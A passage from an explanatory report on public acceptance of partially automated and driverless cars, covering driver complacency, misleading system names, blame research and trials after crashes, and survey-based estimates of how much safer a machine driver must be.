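Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed a broader sample of 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, but the study covers stated intentions to use Level 3 cars, which need a driver on standby but not one who is always watching. Perceived usefulness had the largest weight, at 0.38. This means that drivers who rated the car's usefulness one standard deviation above average would score 0.38 standard deviations higher on intending to use it,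 if their other answers were the same. Social influence, the sense that people who matter to the respondent would approve, came next at 0.33, followed by expected enjoyment at 0.19. Ease of use (0.05) and having the necessary knowledge and support (0.03) had very small weights.

The weight of social influence rises to 0.83 when its indirect effects are included, but that figure assumes that other people's approval makes a car seem more useful and more fun, and never the reverse. The direct weights are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because respondents' ratings of the car's usefulness matched their intention to use it so closely that the two sets of questions barely measured different things. Both the model and the interviews indicate that people want these systems because they expect to find them useful and pleasant, but the model has no separate term for perceived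 risk, so it can't show how much danger people would accept in exchange.

### How attention fades

Users most value relief from the work of driving, but this relief also creates a risk, since part of that work is watching the road. Drivers can become complacent without ever deciding to take a risk. A new user watches closely, and for hours nothing goes wrong. Each look at the road takes a little effort and reveals nothing to correct, so the driver looks less often. Nothing goes wrong then either, and the glances away get longer. When the car does make a mistake, the driver has to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel, and may not have time to do so.

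*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Their trust grew mostly over the first five drives, which took about three and a half hours. They also tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training if they never ran into them. In a German simulator study of a Level 3 car, people who had read an introduction written to raise their trust looked away from the road more, took over more slowly in an emergency, and were more likely to crash than people who had read one written to lower it. These results may not carry over to supervised systems on real roads, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away.

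Cameras in real cars have recorded the same decline in attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

A later month-long study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at drivers using Pilot Assist. Its 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time, according to Malay Mail (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that some drivers multitasked more as they got used to the system, but others were more distracted with it from the beginning. Complacency can't explain the second group, because they hadn't yet had a long period of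 trouble-free driving with the system. They may have seen it as a chance to use their phones.

In a companion study, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. When Autopilot reminded them to pay attention, they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and many soon learned the timing of the reminders. This response time doesn't show how fast they could have dealt with a hazard, because a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up from a phone.

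### Why drivers watched the worse system more closely

In the Delft interviews, 46 drivers described taking their eyes off the road while using Autopilot. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Another had worked on a laptop until the police pulled the car over for speeding through a small town. Nordhoff and colleagues found no such complacency with FSD Beta, which made many more mistakes. Twenty-five drivers said FSD Beta made driving more work, and 19 said it made driving more stressful. Drivers compared using it to babysitting or supervising a drunk toddler, and one counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round trip.

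Drivers may have been more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot for several reasons. The most obvious is that frequent failures keep people alert. A driver who has to correct the car four times a mile never goes long enough without a failure for attention to fade. But FSD Beta was also used on city streets, where most people watch more closely anyway, while the cars still ran the older software on highways. Tesla had picked the testers partly for their high safety scores, and had warned them that the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time." They had been using it for eight months on average, compared with 27 for Autopilot, and some switched it on specifically to look for errors.

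If failures kept drivers alert, their attention should fall as the software improves. The 2024 interviews fit this prediction. By then FSD had improved, and some of its users sounded like the Autopilot users of 2022. One had fallen asleep at the wheel for a few seconds on the highway. Another said that on long drives "you could zone out" and not remember driving. But others stayed wary. One "never fully" trusted it, and another had to relearn what the car could do after each software update. Updates may therefore interrupt complacency for a while, even when they improve the software. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 17 people, none of whom are known to have taken part in the earlier study.

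Better software could leave a supervised car no safer if its driver pays less attention. In the earlier illustration, the system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 999 of every 1,000, so the car crashes once every 10 million miles. If an update cuts the errors to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 99 of every 100, the crash rate stays the same. If the driver catches only 95 of every 100, the car crashes once every 2 million miles, five times as often as before the update. These numbers are invented, and real drivers may relax much less, but a tenfold improvement in the software is not enough to guarantee a safer car.

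### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Crash records should show whether the system's help outweighs the driver's lost attention. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that studies insurance claims, found early signs that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. Later work has not confirmed this. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared the crash rates of model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs with and without partial automation, looking for any benefit beyond that of simpler safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

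The BMWs with partial automation did not crash significantly less than those with only lane departure prevention. The Rogues with ProPILOT crashed less on highways, where drivers use it, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have it on. The system can't prevent crashes when it is off, so the advantage probably came at least partly from something else, such as differences in who bought the better-equipped cars.

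IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a comfort feature, like heated seats, rather than a way to prevent crashes. That seems fair for the cars it studied, but they are old and their systems did far less than FSD does now, so the result doesn't show whether FSD prevents crashes. The study also didn't find that partial automation made crashes more common. If drivers pay less attention with these systems on but don't crash more, the automation may be roughly making up for their inattention.

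### Names and what people expect from them

In a survey reported in *What's In A Name?* (2018), by the American motoring association AAA, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. In the later IIHS survey, only 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The two surveys' questions differed, but such names may well be more misleading to people who have never used the systems than to those who have.

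Singer and Jenness tested the effect of a system's name in an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. They trained 90 people to use General Motors' Super Cruise without telling them its real name. Some learned to use it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. The others knew it as "DriveAssist", and their materials stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information. Everyone then drove with the system on for about 35 minutes on a Maryland highway.

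After the training, 88 of the 90 correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. In all eight situations that the researchers described, including one with a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was still more confident that the car would avoid a collision. They were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that the car responded to vehicles behind and beside it, and more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving.

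After driving the car, both groups were more confident in the system in several situations, including some it could not handle, such as lanes shifted by roadworks. Near the end of the outward leg, the system handed back control without advance notice, sounding a beep and flashing a red light on the wheel. Some participants took five seconds or more to respond (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). A car at 60 mph travels 440 feet in five seconds. Participants given a live demonstration beforehand were the least likely to respond promptly.

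The experiment changed the name and the emphasis of the training together, so it can't show the effect of the name alone. Regulators have still had to rule on names. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge who heard the case wrote that Tesla's naming follows "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers," according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

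The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV softened this and gave the company 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot". Tesla did so and kept its licences, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms. It had already changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Dropping "Autopilot" probably had little effect on Tesla, since the company withdrew basic Autopilot from new cars during the same weeks.

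Buyers who say that Tesla misled them have had less success so far. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of Californians could not sue as a group over Tesla's claims about its cars' self-driving hardware. The judges thought the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before buying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claims were false, and the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Researchers face a similar difficulty, because an experiment can show that a message raises expectations on average but not that a particular owner believed it.

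Tesla has changed the system's name in Europe but kept most of its marketing message. Germany's transport ministry said in October 2026 that "Full Self-Driving Supervised" was misleading because the system does not take over all of the driving. Lambert reports that Tesla had offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" during talks in September, and that Germany will support its approval across the European Union. Apart from the name, the new German web page is a translation of the American one, including the claim that the system is seven times safer than human drivers and a final section headed "The future is autonomous." The AAA Foundation's experiment changed both the name and the emphasis, so it does not show that changing the name alone will lower expectations.

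### Whether drivers want safeguards

Many drivers accept safeguards that keep them involved in driving. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of more than 1,000 drivers, more of whom preferred lane centering that required their hands on the wheel than the hands-free kind. They overwhelmingly wanted the driver, not the car, to start a lane change. Most were also comfortable with the car monitoring them, whether through sensors in the wheel, a camera on their hands or a camera on their face.

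Drivers' answers about what they would buy suggest that a carmaker would lose few customers by requiring hands on the wheel, and might gain some. Among drivers who wanted to use lane centering, more than three quarters of those who preferred it hands-free said they would buy a car with either version. Of the others, about two thirds said they would buy a car with the hands-on version, and fewer than half said they would buy one with the hands-free version. The regular users in the other IIHS survey also mostly approved of safeguards, and the vast majority of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful.

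People's behavior is less consistent. In the Delft interviews, 21 drivers described driving hands-free with Autopilot for longer than it allowed, some by hanging weights on the wheel to fool its sensor. In the consumer survey, some of those who preferred the hands-free version said it would give them more opportunity to do other things. People also buy cars with weak safeguards. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* lists only one system, on the Lexus LS, as acceptable, and rates the Tesla Model 3 poor. Perhaps buyers cared about safeguards but cared more about other things, or assumed that any car on sale would have good ones.

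### Why people carry on after seeing it fail

A driver who keeps using a supervised system after seeing it fail may understand the risk and accept it, misunderstand what the system can't do, or trust themselves to step in when it goes wrong. A count of users doesn't distinguish between these cases, but different things would make the driver stop in each.

The main evidence for informed acceptance is that drivers use the systems selectively. The FSD users who avoided city streets because the car "makes more bad decisions there" had learned one of its limits and acted on it. But their knowledge came from errors they could see, so they didn't know how often the software makes rare, fatal errors.

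Drivers can use a system regularly and still misunderstand how it responds to their steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) showed 1,260 regular users a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked how their own system would respond. Most thought it would stay on and keep helping. That is correct for the Ford and Nissan systems, but Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering when the driver steers. A Tesla driver who makes a small correction and then relaxes, thinking that Autopilot is still steering, may be in a car that nobody is steering.

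With practice, drivers become more confident in their ability to intervene. One FSD user said that after a few takeovers "it wasn't as scary anymore." But drivers can only take over successfully when an error leaves them enough time to react, and the errors behind the low-visibility crashes may not have. Interviews also overrepresent successful takeovers, because drivers killed by errors they failed to catch cannot be interviewed.

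Whether drivers step in also depends on the car. In the same survey, IIHS asked how people would pass a trailer that was touching their lane line. Drivers whose systems allow shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would pass with no hands on the wheel than drivers whose systems don't, and 48% less likely if the trailer had been weaving. The researchers suspect that drivers hesitate to intervene when doing so switches the system off and they have to turn it back on, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. If so, some people who count on themselves to take over will delay doing it just to avoid turning the system back on.

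Better information should change the behaviour of a driver who misunderstands the system. It would have little effect on one who has already weighed the risk, or on one who knows the system fails but expects to catch its errors, and so is hardly tolerating them.

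## Who is blamed when a supervised car crashes

A supervised car has someone at the wheel whose job is to catch the machine's errors, so there is always a person to blame after a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. This could help explain why Tesla's crashes have not visibly put off its customers, who may hear about a crash and conclude that the driver failed rather than the car. The explanation holds only if people blame drivers more than machines, and if blaming the driver makes them more willing to accept the machine. Psychologists have studied the first condition far more than the second.

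### When driver and machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six colleagues ran the best-known experiments on who is blamed when a supervised car crashes, published as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most of the stories, the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver kept heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much blame each driver deserved. In the first three studies they also rated how far each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

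When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether it was a human or a machine made little difference. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average blame ratings for each type of car. In the first study, the average was 87 for a human who wrongly took over from a machine and 84 for a machine that wrongly took over from a human.

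When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more in all five studies, but by very different amounts.

| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2017) | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 (2017) | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 (2016) | 389 online workers | Dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
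| 4 (2019) | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 (2019) | 2,000 people representative of the US population | Mock news article | 2.6 |

The 17-point gap in the first two studies is too high for a car like a Tesla, because it includes cars that a human drives and the machine takes over only in an emergency. When the machine drove and the human watched, the gap was about 16 points in the first study and 11 in the second.

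The gap shrank from 10.7 points in Study 4 to 2.6 in Study 5, the only study with a representative sample. Both studies used the same kind of mock news article, so the drop probably comes from differences between the participants. The online workers were younger, with a median age of 33 in Study 1, compared with 49 in Study 5. The human still got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups in Study 5, which suggests that the effect is real. But a difference of less than three points would do little to protect a carmaker from public anger. The pedestrian died in every story, so the experiments don't show how people judge a crash that kills the driver, as several of the early Autopilot crashes did.

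In Study 2, participants gave a machine that hit a pedestrian a blame score of 76 when it drove alone and 60 when a human was supervising it. The supervisor scored 70, not much less than the 76 for a human driving an ordinary car. Elish's metaphor doesn't quite fit these results, because participants blamed the machine less when it had a supervisor but did not shift that blame to the supervisor.

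Nearly every crash that a supervised system causes also looks like a failure by its driver, so people put some of the blame on the driver, which they can't do when a driverless taxi causes a crash.

### When the driver had little chance to prevent the crash

In a missed intervention, the human could have stepped in and didn't. Real drivers may get too little warning, or may have stopped paying attention after hours without trouble. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people make allowances for this. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each person one of five stories. In all five, a car has been driving itself successfully for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and asks its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn doesn't, and the car crashes. In one story,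 Robyn is paying full attention. In the others, Robyn is looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn for the crash. In every version, they held Robyn most responsible, rating the car about 65 points lower on a 100-point scale and its maker about 56 points lower. They blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming, which people don't choose to do, as for reading the news.

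Many participants blamed Robyn, the driver, because Robyn had chosen to use the system and knew it needed watching. People might similarly blame a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations without checking them. Only a few participants mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react, and they blamed the driver less.

The gap is much larger here than in any of Awad and Levine's studies, and the story may explain part of the difference. The car detected that it couldn't handle the situation and alerted its driver, as she would have expected, so Robyn was the only one who clearly broke a rule. In the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's software gave a late warning or none, and people might blame the maker more for those. Most participants had also never or only rarely driven a partially automated car, and the researchers didn't tell them how hard it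 is to keep watching one.

People often blame the driver, which some researchers think is unfair. Mukherjee and colleagues connect this blame with "autonowashing", marketing that makes a driver-assistance system seem more autonomous than it is. Companies that do this encourage drivers to trust the system too much, and the drivers bear the consequences when it fails.

### Studies that found more blame for the machine

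*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments on partially automated cars by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues. When the automated system caused a crash, participants blamed the system and its maker more than they blamed a human driver who caused one. They also thought the victim should get more compensation, and judged the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone.

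These results are consistent with the finding about shared mistakes, because each of Liu's crashes had a single cause. But Awad and Levine found roughly equal blame in single-cause crashes, so the number of mistakes can't fully explain the difference. Liu's wording may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu's stories attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, while most drivers have been inattentive at some point.

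Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with 206 people in Britain. Half read about incidents involving a driverless car with no human supervisor, and the other half read about the same incidents with an experienced human driver. In five of the six scenarios, participants blamed the driverless car more than the human driver and trusted it less. The exception was a scenario with a bus, in which they blamed the human much more. A second experiment found that this was because participants expected a human to foresee that kind of danger but didn't expect a machine to.

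Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judge each driver by what they think it should be able to do. Their instructions may have raised expectations of the machine by describing it as an advanced system "with an impeccable safety record". A company that advertises its system as several times safer than a human might raise expectations in the same way, and so receive more blame when the system crashes.

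Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and neither has to supervise the other. Across three studies with 628 people, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, participants blamed whichever had broken a rule, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

The experiments suggest that people blame a machine less when a human was supposed to be watching it, and that without a supervisor they blame it at least as much as they would blame a person. No experiment has varied the supervisor, the wording and people's expectations together, so we don't know how much each affects blame.

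### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to be driverless, but an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

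The NTSB gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, as Awad and Levine note. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020.

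Zhai, Gao and colleagues analysed public comments on Uber's Tempe crash and then ran an experiment based on a similar crash (*When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, 2023). In both, people held the test driver more responsible than the company, but thought the company bore some responsibility too. When the experiment replaced the test driver with an ordinary driver, participants held the driver and the manufacturer equally responsible. Tempe is therefore a poor guide to how people judge Tesla owners, because Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road and Tesla owners pay partly to be relieved of that task.

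News coverage can also direct attention to the driver. After the fatal Autopilot crash of May 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares news reports of crashes from 2015 to 2025. In those reports, distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for partially automated cars and 9.8% for other vehicles. Journalists may look harder for a distracted driver when the car has automation, or the drivers may have been more distracted, which would fit the research on complacency.

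### Benavides v. Tesla

Awad and Levine predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the driver and the machine had made mistakes, and so would put too little pressure on them to improve their cars. Consistent with this prediction, California juries found for Tesla in two early Autopilot trials in 2023, but a Florida jury found against the company in 2025.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued McGee was entirely at fault.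 The company also said he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored them better.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These add up to $42.6 million, Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in harm. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

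Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to overturn the verdict.

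Tesla's other supporters focus on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, notes that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the foundation argues that Tesla could not have committed either because it followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings. A Florida appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2025 when it rejected punitive damages over the 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry.

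The foundation wants any punitive award to be no larger than the compensatory damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share would be about $128 million. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so the effect of a limit depends on which figure is used.

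The court could strike out the punitive damages and still leave the maker's 33% share of the fault in place. The division of fault is better evidence than the damages of how the jurors saw the crash. They held the driver mainly responsible, as participants did in the experiments, but also blamed the maker. Awad and Levine were right that people would blame the driver most, but their expectation that the company would therefore face few consequences was wrong in this case.

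One verdict can't establish a trend. Companies often settle the cases they expect to lose, as Tesla did in 2024 with the family of a driver who died in California in 2018, so the cases that reach a jury are unrepresentative. Even a $243 million award may not put much pressure on Tesla. At the American price, the 870,000 or more people who pay monthly for FSD would bring in about $86 million a month, so the award equals less than three months of their fees.

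### Whether blaming drivers protects the product

The argument that blaming the driver protects the product's reputation is strongest for people who think they drive well, as most drivers do. Someone who reads about McGee's phone can decide that they would never have reached for it. They then blame McGee and conclude very little about Autopilot from the crash. This fits the interviews in which FSD users said they relied on their own ability to take over, but it is still a guess about what they think when they read about a crash.

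Blaming drivers could also discourage buyers, since they would be the ones blamed. Anyone who learns that a jury assigned McGee two thirds of the fault has a reason to avoid supervised systems, or to wait for one whose maker accepts responsibility. Awad and Levine suggest that people may come to prefer systems for which the public would blame the machine.

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Du and Li (2021), in *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*. They described a crash like the one in Tempe to 1,524 people and asked how the law should divide liability between the driver and the maker. Slightly more than half said the driver should bear all or most of it. Each person was then told a randomly assigned legal outcome. Participants who disagreed with the outcome found the crash less acceptable, trusted automated cars less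 and were less inclined to buy one. These effects were larger when the driver was given more liability than they thought right than when the maker was.

If this result holds outside the experiment, a carmaker gains nothing by blaming drivers more than the public thinks is fair, and may lose by it. By the same reasoning, a verdict like the one in Benavides might even help sales if people think it divided the fault fairly. But the experiment measured only what people said they intended to do after an invented crash.

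The Tempe crash is harder to reconcile with the idea that blaming the driver protects the technology's reputation. Public fear of self-driving cars rose soon after the crash, even though a human had been at the wheel. But prosecutors had not yet charged anyone, so the rise doesn't show how people would have reacted if they had already decided the driver was to blame.

Tesla's quarterly subscription totals are too coarse to show whether the Benavides verdict or NHTSA's investigations deterred buyers. To find out whether blame affects purchases, researchers would have to ask owners whom they blamed for a real crash and then see which of them kept paying. No published study seems to have done this.

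## Experiments on how safe a machine driver must be

Regulators have to decide how safe a driverless car must be before any crash happens. Several research teams have tried to find out what level of safety the public requires, either by asking people directly or by inferring it from their other answers. Participants mostly judged cars with no human to catch errors, so the results don't show how safe a supervised system such as FSD would have to be.

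### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, derived a much-quoted threshold from a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China. Interviewers approached them in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the sample was not representative even of Tianjin. The researchers randomly assigned 239 people to judge the risks of human-driven cars and 260 to judge those of driverless cars. Each person read a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and marked each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

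Nobody in the survey said that driverless cars should be four times as safe. The researchers inferred this by comparing the two groups. Each tenfold rise in risk cost about the same number of acceptances, so they fitted a straight line to the share of people accepting a risk against the logarithm of that risk. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, give the equations for deaths:

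Human-driven cars: A = −0.079 ln(r) − 0.535

Driverless cars: A = −0.072 ln(r) − 0.539

Here A is the share of people who accept the risk, and r is each person's yearly chance of dying on the road. Setting A to 0.5 and solving for r gives the risk that half of each group would accept. This is about one death a year for every 480,000 people for human-driven cars, and about one for every 2 million for driverless cars. Driverless cars would therefore have to be a little over four times as safe to be accepted by the same share of people. The ratio is 3.3 for 30% acceptance and 6.4 for 80%, with an average of 4.7.

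The ratio is large partly because acceptance fell slowly as risk rose, by only 17 or 18 percentage points for a tenfold increase. At the same risk, acceptance was about 10 points lower in the group judging driverless cars than in the other group, and closing that gap takes roughly a fourfold cut in risk. If people had been twice as sensitive to the size of the risk, the same gap would have implied that driverless cars need to be only about twice as safe. People who struggle to tell small risks apart will respond weakly to changes in risk whatever they think of machines. The groups were also small enough that chance alone could put the estimate off by about a factor of two in either direction.

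The answers about human drivers are a reason not to take the absolute numbers literally. Half of the people asked about human drivers would accept only a risk about 90 times lower than the actual risk in China, which the World Health Organization put at 18.8 deaths a year per 100,000 people. By the fitted line, only about 14% would accept the actual risk, yet presumably nearly all of them used the roads. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain that people tolerate more danger than they call acceptable because they need to travel. The ratio between the two groups' thresholds is more trustworthy than either threshold alone, since people probably overstate their demands for both kinds of car.

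The researchers nonetheless proposed two safety standards. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018) reports that the risk would be "tolerable" if driverless cars prevented 75–80% of current deaths. It would be "broadly acceptable" only at about a hundredth of today's level, comparable to rail and commercial aviation. Engineers have since used the lower figure. For example, *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites it in setting out what society requires of these cars. A ten-point gap between two groups of passers-by in one city is weak evidence for such a requirement.

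### Trust, fear and disbelief

Liu, Wang and Vincent ran four studies to see whether the result held elsewhere and what caused it. The first compared China with South Korea, but it reused the same 499 Chinese participants, so only the 549 Koreans provided a new test. The Koreans' answers implied that driverless cars should be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven cars for deaths, averaged over different levels of acceptance, and about four times as safe for injuries. The agreement between the countries makes it more likely that people do hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers. But 28% of the Koreans who judged driverless cars said they had never heard of them.

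In the second study, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with a human driver or in a driverless car, and read that the driver or car was as safe as human drivers are on average. On scales from 1 to 10, those in the driverless group felt more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0), had less trust in the driving (5.4 against 6.4) and found the risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). When the researchers estimated how much of the gap in acceptance each feeling accounted for, only trust explained it, although fear differed more between the groups.

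The third study repeated this with 273 Korean students and also asked whether they would be willing to ride. Trust again explained why they found the risk less acceptable. But fear accounted for about three times as much of the gap in willingness to ride as trust did, so someone may find a driverless taxi's risk acceptable and still be too afraid to ride in one.

Students rated how much they trusted the driving performance of the car or driver just after reading that the two were equally safe. Some students who gave the car a lower score may not have believed this. If so, the experiment measured disagreement about the facts as well as a higher standard for machines.

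In the fourth study, 120 Koreans answered questions about a driverless taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. The researchers compared their answers with those about the human taxi driver in the third study. Acceptance of the risk was almost identical (4.61 against 4.62), and willingness to ride did not differ significantly, but fear of the driverless taxi was still clearly higher (5.4 against 3.5). The researchers took this as support for the figure of "four to five times", but they didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe. In the third study, an equally safe driverless taxi scored only about 0.6 below the human driver on acceptance, so people might have accepted the risk of a taxi twice as safe about as readily as that of the human driver.

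### Three ways of stating a threshold

Some studies state safety as a multiple and others as the share of accidents a car would avoid. A car that avoids a share p of the average driver's accidents still has 1 − p of them, so it is 1/(1 − p) times as safe. The last column of the table below applies each reduction to the 2025 American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, assuming that deaths fall in proportion to accidents.

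| Accidents avoided | Times as safe as the average driver | Deaths per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.55 |
| 66% | 3 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 4 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.01 |

Percentages near the top of the scale are easy to misjudge. Someone who moves a slider from 80% to 90% to express slightly more caution is asking for the remaining accidents to be halved, the same proportional reduction as going from 0% to 50%.

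Other studies express the required safety as a percentile rank, such as safer than 75% of drivers. Converting a rank into a multiple of average safety requires knowing how accidents are spread among drivers. In a hypothetical town, 90 drivers each crash once every 20 years and ten reckless drivers each crash once every two years. The average is one crash per driver every ten and a half years, so a machine twice as safe as average would crash about once every 21 years and be safer than every driver in town. A machine as safe as the average would be safer than only the ten reckless drivers. In this town, requiring a car to be safer than 79% of drivers would be much less strict than requiring it to avoid 79% of accidents.

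### What Americans asked of machines and of human drivers

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies of how safe a driver must be before Americans will accept a ride. The first analyzed answers from 1,745 people in a sample that the polling company YouGov drew to represent the country. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered driverless cars, and the rest imagined that the companies had measured how safely each of their human drivers drove. Everyone used a slider to set the smallest reduction in accidents, compared with an average driver, at which they would take the ride.

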